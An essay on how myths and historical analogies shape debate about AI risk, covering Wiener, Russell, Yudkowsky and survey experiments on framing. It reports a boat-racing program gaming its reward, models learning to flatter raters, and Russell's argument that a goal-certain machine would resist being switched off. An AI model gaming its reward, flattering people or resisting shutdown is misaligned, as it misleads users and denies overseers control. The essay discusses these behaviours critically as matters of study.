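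A myth can explain a danger or suggest where to look for one, much as comparing nanotubes to asbestos suggested what to test in them.

### Wishes granted to the letter

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used stories in this careful way. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) responds to people who thought that a machine could produce only what its makers had put in, and would therefore always stay under control. Wiener pointed to IBM's checkers-playing machines, which stopped from time to time to review past games and work out which weighting of factors, such as pieces gained, best matched the games that players had won. After 10 to 20 hours, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

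Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late, because the machine worked faster than they could follow.

Wiener then turned to tales of magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, can't stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned while looking up the right spell in his master's library. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Factory machinery then kills his son, and the company sends £200 as consolation. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained that magic in both tales is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

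His own examples were more ordinary. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, unless its programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

The danger in these cases arises only when the stated purpose leaves something out and nobody can step in before the damage is done. People usually work toward what they want in stages, checking as they go, so they can turn back. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car that had no handle for taking over. He also doubted that "failsafe" devices were enough. Engineers can make a pump fail harmlessly because they know how pumps fail, but this is of little use against a danger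 nobody has recognised.

Wiener's argument does not depend on the broom and the paw, because his bottle factory example illustrates the same point, and later experiments have confirmed the mechanism. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

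The tales also mislead about how literally machines take requests. Wiener expected machines to be as literal as magic, but a modern chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and if someone asks it how to raise £200, it will assume they want to keep their son. The story of the broom is a better comparison for a developer training a model to score well on some measure than for a person typing a request, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, including tricks the developer never thought of.

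The monkey's paw is also a rigged example, because in Jacobs's story a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate. The paw could have supplied the £200 in many ways, and an agent that merely didn't care about the son would have no special reason to choose the one that killed him. A badly stated goal makes some kind of harm likely, but not the cruellest kind. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is misleadingly comforting, since the master returns in time, a rescue Wiener called a deus ex machina.

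The golem, a servant that a rabbi of Prague shapes from clay, often appears beside the broom as a warning about literal commands. Wiener put the golem in his title, but only as the ancestor of the machine, and he did not tell the story about literal commands. In a well-known version of that story, the rabbi's wife sends the golem for water and it keeps fetching it until the house floods. Yudl Rosenberg published this version in 1909, passing it off as a much older manuscript, and the scene closely resembles Goethe's 1797 poem about the apprentice. Counting the golem and the broom as two ancient traditions with the same warning may therefore count one story twice. In other versions, the rabbi forgets to switch the golem off before the Sabbath and it runs wild, which is a warning about maintenance.

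### Midas and his gold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, prefers the story of King Midas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, which turned out to include his food and his family. Unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, who was lazy and forgot a spell, Midas asked for exactly what he thought he wanted, but he was mistaken.

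Russell concludes that if people can't state their goals completely, engineers should not build machines that pursue a fixed goal with total confidence. He wants machines that are uncertain what people want, and that therefore ask, watch and let people switch them off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

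The myth has no equivalent of that last step, and its ending varies. Russell has Midas die in misery, while in Ovid's version the god takes pity on him and he washes the gift away in a river. Neither ending is evidence about the central question, which is whether people could take back a goal they had given to a superintelligence.

Midas also made a single wish, whereas developers of today's chatbots train them partly on human judgements of many answers rather than writing down one goal. The resulting errors are often subtler than food turning to gold. For example, people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter them.

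### The absent maker and the open jar

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the best-known story about a creation that turns on its maker, Victor Frankenstein runs out of the room when his creature opens its eyes, and he takes no care of it afterwards. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family, tries to befriend them, and is beaten. It turns to murder only after people have repeatedly rejected it. People usually take the novel as a warning against making such things at all, but the creature becomes violent because of neglect, so the story fits a developer that releases a product and doesn't find out what happens next. Finding out matters because a product can do much worse in use than in its developer's tests, as Epic's sepsis tool did in hospitals.

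*Frankenstein* misleads about motive. Shelley's creature is violent because it is lonely, so a reader might conclude that a machine would be safe if its makers treated it well. The boat-racing program had no grievance. A system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers are attentive, and it can do harm without feeling anything.

In the Greek poet Hesiod's account, Pandora opens a jar, which a Renaissance translation turned into a box, and permanently releases evils among humankind. The story fits the publication of a model's weights, since a company can't call back copies that strangers have already downloaded. But Pandora had only one jar, and AI companies decide whether to release each new model, which was Marcus's point about more bottles.

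Booker's genie is an odder choice for something irreversible, because the jinni in *The Thousand and One Nights* goes back into his jar. A fisherman frees the jinni, who has sworn to kill whoever lets him out. The fisherman pretends not to believe that so large a being could fit in so small a jar, and when the jinni goes back in to prove it, the fisherman shuts the lid. Wiener retold this tale too, and in 1960 he listed it among his stories of literal-minded magic. It doesn't belong there, because this jinni grants no wish and acts out of resentment.

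The story of the fisherman who tricks the genie back into its bottle is no better as evidence than the proverb "the genie is out of the bottle." But the proverb disarms concern in an unusual way, because listeners may stay as worried as before and still lose their readiness to act.

### "That is just *Terminator*"

A story can also be used to make a fear look foolish. Isaac Asimov, who wrote some of the most influential fiction about robots, was tired of plots in which they destroyed their makers, and he called the usual fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex". He expected engineers to build safety into robots as they put handles on knives. That argument is reasonable, and people can examine whether engineers know how to make a particular technology safe. But calling the fear a complex treats it as a psychological condition, which lets people dismiss it without answering it.

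In Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin warns that some robots with weakened safety rules are dangerous, and a colleague teases her about her "Frankenstein complex." One of these robots, which went into hiding after an angry man told it to get lost, later tries to attack her. The story doesn't show that people who give similar warnings in real life are right, because Asimov could have written any ending.

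Today the usual label is *Terminator*, after the 1984 film in which a military computer starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. If someone says that an AI system might resist being switched off, someone else may reply that this is just *Terminator*. But the idea's appearance in a film doesn't settle whether AI systems resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, explains why films are not evidence for or against concern about a technology. He complained that more than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe these stories were prophecies, but they treated them as past cases, asking "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might have used about a medieval Italian city.

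Yudkowsky points out that a novelist has to commit to one version of events and can't write "I don't know". A novelist can't, for example, have the hero creep through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability, and a black discus with 45%. Storytellers also need a good fight, so sudden extinction wouldn't make an entertaining film, however likely it is. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning.

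The larger harm occurs before anyone argues about likelihood, when a story sets which scenario people discuss. A detailed scenario such as *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, is one of an enormous number of possible futures, and most of the work lies in finding evidence that singles it out. People who begin by asking whether *The Matrix* will happen skip that work. They also adopt the film's picture of armies in a long struggle and overlook the possibility that a much more intelligent system would win without a fight. Yudkowsky adds that making everyone start by refuting *Terminator* would be one of the most effective ways to skew the debate.

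Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt that linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky indignantly objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

A danger's appearance in fiction is also no reason to dismiss it. Studios would have made *Terminator* whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, because films about killer robots sell tickets, so the film's existence isn't evidence for or against the danger. H. G. Wells wrote novels about a time machine, a Martian invasion and, in 1914, "atomic bombs" dropped from aircraft. A reader in 1939 who dismissed atomic bombs because Wells had written about them would have been badly wrong, as would one who expected Martians, and both would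 have needed physics to tell the two ideas apart.

An opinion deserves little weight when fiction is its only source. If a hundred people fear AI because they all saw the same film, their agreement adds nothing to the case that AI is dangerous, and a poll that counts them measures the film's influence. But their reasons for believing the claim don't weaken it if someone else has evidence for it.

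### What stories do to public opinion

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worried that fiction was distorting the public's view of AI. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* drew on four workshops, held in 2017 and 2018 with a Cambridge research centre and attended by more than 150 experts. It traces intelligent machines back to the golden maidens who serve the smith-god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*, and to the bronze giant Talos, who threw stones at pirates. One speaker had analysed a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Western films leaned towards hostile machines, while Japanese fiction more often had friendly ones, such as the robot cat Doraemon, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

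The experts feared that exaggerated hopes and fears could misinform debate, with consequences for research, funding and regulation. This was a fair concern, but the evidence was mostly the participants' own judgement, and the workshops didn't measure how any film affected its viewers. The project also started from a perceived gap between frightening stories and the actual state of the science. That judgement was about the science of 2018 and needs to be reassessed now that OpenAI's leaders themselves propose limits on superintelligence. The criticism of humanoid robots holds up better, since the systems that worry people most today have no bodies.

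*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper, tested opinion more directly by surveying a representative sample of the British public about eight common stories of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, one about AI making life easier and the other about AI extending it, aroused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which sounds like the influence of films. But a survey of this kind can't distinguish people made anxious by a film from people anxious about their jobs.

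In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming brings on an ice age within days, which scientists agreed could not happen. The researcher Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the film's release and found that about half of those who had seen it said it had made them more worried about climate change. The film had increased their worry about a real danger by showing them an impossible one, so even a change of opinion in the right direction tells us little about whether a story is sound.

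### Is superintelligence the myth?

Some critics say that superintelligence is itself a myth, and a profitable one. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made this case about AGI, which it called "the argument to end all arguments". It argued that because AGI is always said to be close, investors keep paying for data centres and governments have an excuse to neglect the harm that present systems do. It said that warnings of catastrophe also help the industry, because they advertise the product's power and encourage the United States to race China.

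Part of this is persuasive. The institute's best example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who argued that the energy use of data centres was justified because people aren't organised to solve climate change and AI had the best chance of solving it. His argument has the weakness of a myth, because it has a happy ending but no account of how AI would get governments to do what they have so far refused to do.

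Warnings about AI can be true even if AI companies profit from them. Companies that sell fire insurance gain when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. AI companies would also gain if the public thought of AI as an ordinary product that needed no special rules, so they have reasons both to encourage fear and to reduce it. Some of the warnings come from people who gave up a position to make them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who left Google in 2023 and then spoke freely about his fears.

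The institute's remaining evidence that AGI is far off is now dated. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That was a serious reason for doubt in early 2025, although it left other approaches open. The institute also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as too narrow a test to show much. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Solving test problems is still not the same as curing cancer, so the institute's complaint about the test stands, but its description of AI models as shallow is much harder to defend.

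The institute used a precedent of its own, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s. The programme failed to produce the broad advances in AI it was meant to deliver, and the institute compared it to current AI development because both relied on more computing power and data. But one of the programme's aims was a self-driving vehicle, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The failure is therefore better evidence that such promises are made too early than that they are empty.

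Lindsay (2025), who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, makes a related charge in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy, with a godlike machine, a faithful few who upload their minds, and an apocalypse for everyone else. The likeness is real, but by itself it is as little evidence about the dangers of AGI as the likeness to *Terminator*, because people have prophesied the end of the world for thousands of years for reasons unconnected with computers.

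Lindsay also says that Henry Kissinger and his co-authors contradict themselves by predicting that AI will both determine the world's order and destabilise it, and that anything follows from a contradiction. But nuclear weapons did both. He thinks the chance of AGI is about zero, because computers don't care about anything and judgement will remain a human job. This is a real claim about the mechanism, but it may not settle whether AI is dangerous, since the boat didn't care about anything either. His strongest argument is probably his warning that armies will trust AI too much and stumble into long wars, which doesn't depend on any view of AGI.

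### Two popes named Leo

In 1964, Wiener described the use of automation for private profit or nuclear war as simony, after Simon Magus, who in the Bible tries to buy the apostles' miraculous gifts from Saint Peter. He was condemning a motive, so the comparison could be useful without accurately predicting an outcome.

Pope Leo XIV takes his precedent from history. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that his namesake Leo XIII had addressed social questions during the first great industrial revolution (Jesuits Africa). Leo XIII did so in *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or letter to the whole Church, which defended fair wages and workers' associations. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026),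 the new letter suggests that he wants the Church to respond to AI much as it responded to industry.

The comparison justifies a response, so it depends only on AI shifting power and income between people, as factories did, which is reasonable to expect. Jesuits Africa places AI in a "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Simon distrusts this kind of continuity argument, but Jesuits Africa uses the long history to call people to act.

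*Rerum Novarum* also offers a warning about timing that its admirers may overlook. Leo XIII published it in 1891, about fifty years after British wages had begun to catch up with output, when nearly all the ruined handloom weavers were dead. Leo XIV responded to AI three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

*Rerum Novarum* is less useful to people who fear losing control of AI. It dealt with employers and workers, who were all human. Workers could strike against a factory owner, and governments could tax or regulate him. These remedies worked because he needed other people and had something to lose.

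## What a comparison does to its audience

Pope Leo XIV uses the long history of industry to urge people to act on AI, whereas Simon expects long histories to make people less ready to act. Their disagreement is about how listeners react, so reading the histories more closely won't show who is right. Some researchers have recorded how people use precedents in real debates, and others have run experiments in which one group hears a precedent and another doesn't.

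### One past case, opposite lessons

*The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (Schwarz-Plaschg, 2018) describes a group of Austrian citizens who met to discuss the use in food of nanotechnology, which works with matter at a scale of billionths of a metre. It lists eleven comparisons from the discussion. Five were with genetically modified (GM) food, and each made a different point. People recalled that companies had sold GM food as good for shoppers, and argued that nanofood too would benefit only producers. They also used GM food to discuss whether anyone would buy nanofood with a label on it, whether labelling rules work, and whether the public might reject nanofood altogether. They used medicines as a model for strict regulation and X-rays as a warning about hype.

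The comparisons gave the group a lot to talk about, much of it unrelated to whether nanofood is poisonous. Among scientists and officials, the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos had a narrower effect. It helped to win money for the toxicology that led to the mouse experiments. Researchers managed to answer the question about risks that laboratories can measure, but Schwarz-Plaschg argues that the comparison also confined the debate to those risks, so that questions about who would profit, or what kind of innovation people wanted, got less attention. This is her interpretation, and nobody can test how the debate would have gone without the comparison.

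Officials and citizens drew opposite lessons from the protests against GM food. European policymakers remembered the protests as their own failure, and social scientists called the episode "a cautionary tale of how not to allay public concern" in a 2006 pamphlet. Partly to avoid another such controversy, governments paid for public discussions of nanotechnology. But the citizens who took part tended to remember the GM protests as a success, in which ordinary people had stood up to powerful companies, and some would have welcomed a repeat.

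A companion study, *Nanotechnology is like ... The rhetorical roles of analogies in public engagement*, covers four discussions of this kind and sorts what people were doing with their comparisons:

- arguing that others should accept or reject a particular use of nanotechnology
- making a possible future sound plausible, often so that someone would prevent it
- closing an argument with what Schwarz-Plaschg calls a "killer analogy"
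- separating one use from another, with the point that "nano is not like nano"

"That is just *Terminator*" is an analogy that can shut down discussion of AI. Debates about AI would benefit from distinguishing between kinds of AI more often, since software that predicts sepsis and a chatbot that writes essays have little in common except the label. One researcher concludes that members of the public use analogies to make arguments as well as to understand unfamiliar things. A listener who assumes that a comparison is only an explanation may therefore miss what the speaker wants.

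### Revolutionary for investors, ordinary for regulators

In 2012 a panel in Vienna discussed nanotechnology in front of young people who had spent a project studying it. The moderator opened by asking whether the fascination with it was like the early fascination with radioactivity. A consumer representative compared it to asbestos instead. A student brought up thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. A chamber of commerce representative answered, "Nano is nothing new, we have been using it for long now." A politician said thalidomide gave some reason for confidence because regulators had learned so much from it, but he admitted that he couldn't guarantee it would never happen again.

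Twelve years earlier, the report behind the US government's nanotechnology programme had said that nanotechnology could prove "at least as significant" for people's health, wealth and lives as four earlier advances combined, including microelectronics and medical imaging. Schwarz-Plaschg quotes both statements and notes that denying novelty is a well-known move among people with a stake in nanotechnology.

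Promoters of a new technology often say "this changes everything" when they want money and "this is nothing new" when somebody proposes a rule. Critics can do the reverse, dismissing the promised benefits as the usual hype while insisting that the dangers are unprecedented. The two statements about nanotechnology, however, came from different people on different continents, so they aren't evidence that any one person argued both ways.

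In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration said it knew of no evidence that foods from genetically modified crops "differ from other foods in any meaningful or uniform way". Monsanto later sold soybeans modified to survive its weedkiller and defended its patents on them before the Supreme Court. Many critics saw a contradiction, since only something new can be patented, but a plant can contain a new combination of genes and still be as safe to eat as its parents.

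In 2023 Altman and his co-founders wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than the technologies people had dealt with before, but in New Delhi in 2026 he compared AI to earlier technologies, saying that "technology always disrupts jobs". He was using the comparison to reassure people about work, not to avoid regulation, which he asked for on both occasions.

To judge a pair of claims like this, it helps to ask whether both depend on the same feature. Manufacturers value many nanomaterials because matter behaves differently at very small sizes, and that is also the reason to test them separately for safety. A company that tells investors about the new behaviour should give regulators the same information. But a claim that a product is revolutionary because it is cheap has no bearing on whether it is toxic.

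### A briefing in Churchill Hall

A precedent can influence people who don't know they have heard one. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a made-up crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. The relevant facts were the same for everyone, but one version set the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and had refugees fleeing in boxcars. The other set it in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and had refugees fleeing in small boats.

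The students who had read the details from the Second World War recommended stronger intervention, yet they didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to that war than the other students did. A speaker who wants an audience to apply the lesson of Munich may not have to argue that the cases are alike, because a few details can bring that lesson to mind.

More recent experiments test explicit appeals to precedent. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, surveyed 4,444 Americans in three studies about imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president orders a strong military response. Some people read only that, while others also read that the president had compared the invasion to Hitler's demands before the Second World War. Across the three studies, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4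 percentage points higher among those who read a historical analogy.

Not every analogy worked. Citing Vietnam or the Philippine–American War had no statistically significant effect when the president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Both wars served as arguments against overthrowing the Iranian government, not for the strike. Blair and colleagues think this explains the result, which suggests that listeners pay some attention to what a precedent supports.

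The comparison improved people's opinion of the president more than their opinion of the plan. Ratings of qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 points, while belief that the plan would succeed rose by 7.8. Von Raumer's made-up lesson from Thucydides worked on Oelssen in much the same way in 1811. But most of the tests in the three studies compared a president who used an analogy with one who gave no reason. In the third study, another group read that experts at the Defense and State Departments recommended the response, and this worked about as well as the analogy. A president who cited only a "gut" feeling did worse, so history may persuade people mainly because it sounds like a reason.

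A comparison can also change people's feelings without changing their opinions about policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky cited Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 to Americans, the Second World War to the British, and the Holocaust to Germans and Israelis. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) reports experiments in all four countries with excerpts from these speeches. The excerpts stirred emotions in every country but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people already thought their country was doing too little.

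Metaphors, which compare things without citing history, have similarly uneven effects. In his 2023 review *AI is Like…*, the legal researcher Matthijs Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people read that crime was either a "beast" or a "virus". The beast group was keener on policing and punishment, while the virus group gave more weight to prevention. Most people in both groups still favoured policing, but the majority was smaller in the virus group. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the work with some changes and found no such effect. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) criticizes researchers for defining frames inconsistently and then crediting them with effects they may not have. The claim that calling AI development a "race" makes governments careless is therefore a reasonable suspicion that still needs evidence.

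### Worry and support for rules

The best test of a reassuring precedent for automation is a survey experiment in *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024). It covered 5,147 workers and job-seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected unemployment to fall. One randomly chosen group then read that new technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make firms more competitive and so lead them to hire. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 rich countries, where total working hours had stayed the same as robots spread.

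Reading the message reduced worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. The average person who had read it was about as worried as the 44th least worried of 100 people who hadn't. The effect lasted until a follow-up survey.

Most of the drop in worry about unemployment came from people who were pessimistic about technology, but their views on policy didn't change. Optimists about technology became less in favor of government measures such as retraining and support for the poor, while people who were neutral became somewhat more in favor. The precedent therefore calmed mainly one group and made another less willing to back government action, which only partly supports Simon's conjecture.

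It would also be unfair to say this message disarmed concern, because it offered evidence and a mechanism and claimed only that job losses were not inevitable. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of systems like ChatGPT remain largely unknown. Anyone who used the same robot study today to calm fears about AI agents would have a much weaker case, unless they could show that firms using agents go on to hire more people.

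No published experiment seems to have given people different historical precedents for AI and then measured their worry or their support for regulation. The nearest is probably *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, such as by saying that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". Others read versions that described the models' mechanisms. The wording made no substantial difference to their views on losing control of AI, on jobs or on safety testing.

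A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, and their views did shift substantially, which shows that a single reading session can change opinions about AI. One passage warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". But the packet contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophe, and no group read the same excerpts without the nuclear comparison, so how much the comparison contributed to the shift is unknown.

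Other recent experiments vary the message about AI without using a precedent:

| Message | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | 2,142 Americans | More optimism and less support for regulation |
| Automation may come soon | 2,440 Americans | Slightly more anxiety, almost no change in views on policy |
| AI could threaten humanity | More than 10,000 people in the US and UK | Concern about present harms stayed high |

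The first result comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, and the second from UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The third is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, and DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, summarises it. This third result counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and lost jobs, though it doesn't show whether governments are as hard to distract.

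A reassuring message reduced support for rules in the first experiment, but an alarming message did not increase it in the second. Two studies on different topics are not enough to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to measure worry and support for action separately, because an audience can become anxious without becoming more willing to act.

A proper test of precedents would be fairly cheap. Everyone would read the same description of an AI system and its risks. One group would read no precedent, another would read about the printing press, and a third about the atom bomb. Half of each group would also read that tests had found the system safe, and the other half that tests had found it evading its supervisors. Researchers would ask everyone how worried they were, then ask again a month later. If the printing press lowered worry just as much in both halves, the precedent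 would be disarming concern, because people would be relaxing regardless of the test results.

### The comparisons people already have

Most people have their own comparisons for AI before any expert offers one. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" and collected nearly 12,000 answers. They sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Genies and fortune-tellers made up 4%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%.

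Hardly anyone mentioned history. The closest group, at 5%, saw AI as a force that would shape the future, and one of its members thought of the time when smartphones took over. No group formed around the printing press or the atom bomb, which senators readily mention. This may be partly because the question asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*. People asked what AI will do to society might well have thought of factories or bombs.

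The answers changed quickly. Over the period, the share that made AI sound human rose by 34% and measured warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. People who made warm comparisons also trusted AI more, but the survey can't show which caused the other. The survey ended in August 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so the mix of comparisons may be quite different now.

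Experts and advocates have more comparisons to draw on. *AI is Like…* lists 55, grouped by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Only a few refer to history, including electricity, fire, nuclear weapons and a fourth industrial revolution. Others, such as "black box", "agent" and "foundation model", are so familiar that people no longer notice they are comparisons or ask what they leave out.

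Maas warns that a comparison can settle a legal question before anyone has argued it. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the programs answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps none of the pictures. A judge who accepts the collage comparison has already partly decided that the companies copied something. Each side chose the comparison that suited it, but the court heard both, while a television audience usually hears only one.

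He also says that in some sense an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is true of "black box", but a prediction based on a precedent, such as "people will soon learn to spot AI fakes, as they did with Photoshop", can turn out to be false.

### Offering a comparison fairly

To avoid misleading people, someone using a precedent can explain its purpose, offer at least one other precedent, and say what each leaves out. Schwarz-Plaschg similarly argues for using several analogies at once. In her view, contradictions between them reflect a technology's many sides rather than people's confusion.

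The evidence that this helps is indirect but encouraging. In 2007 Green and Armstrong, who later compiled the list of 26 alarms, published a much better study of forecasting by analogy. They asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Experts who gave only their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others had to list past cases, rate how similar each one was, and say which outcome it pointed to, and 46% of their forecasts were right. Accuracy was 60% among those who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience with the closest one. These experts may have been better forecasters to begin with, so having a second case may not explain all of the improvement.

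In a 1999 experiment by Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner, business students who compared two negotiation cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy behind both as students who studied the same cases separately. Presenting two precedents one after the other may therefore not be enough, and a speaker should also ask the audience what they have in common.

Simply warning people that analogies mislead is less reliable. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describes an experiment in which people who had learned about overconfidence negotiated much better. In another, people who learned about the habit of blaming others' behaviour on their character and overlooking their circumstances became more prone to it.

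Suppose a head teacher has to explain to parents why older pupils may use a chatbot in some lessons but the youngest may not. Pocket calculators are the obvious precedent, since many parents once feared they would ruin children's arithmetic. A 1986 review of 79 studies found that calculators generally helped pupils' basic skills, except that heavy use in the fourth grade seemed harmful. The precedent therefore gives some support to both the chatbot and the age limit. But unlike a calculator, which does only the sums, a chatbot can write the whole essay and get the facts wrong.

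Social media is a useful second comparison because children took it up before most schools had any rules, and the companies kept changing the product afterwards. However, the comparison leaves out that a school can choose which chatbot to use and when. In both precedents, the effect on children depended a good deal on their age and how they used the technology. A parent who has heard both comparisons is well placed to ask how the school will check that pupils can still write an essay by themselves.
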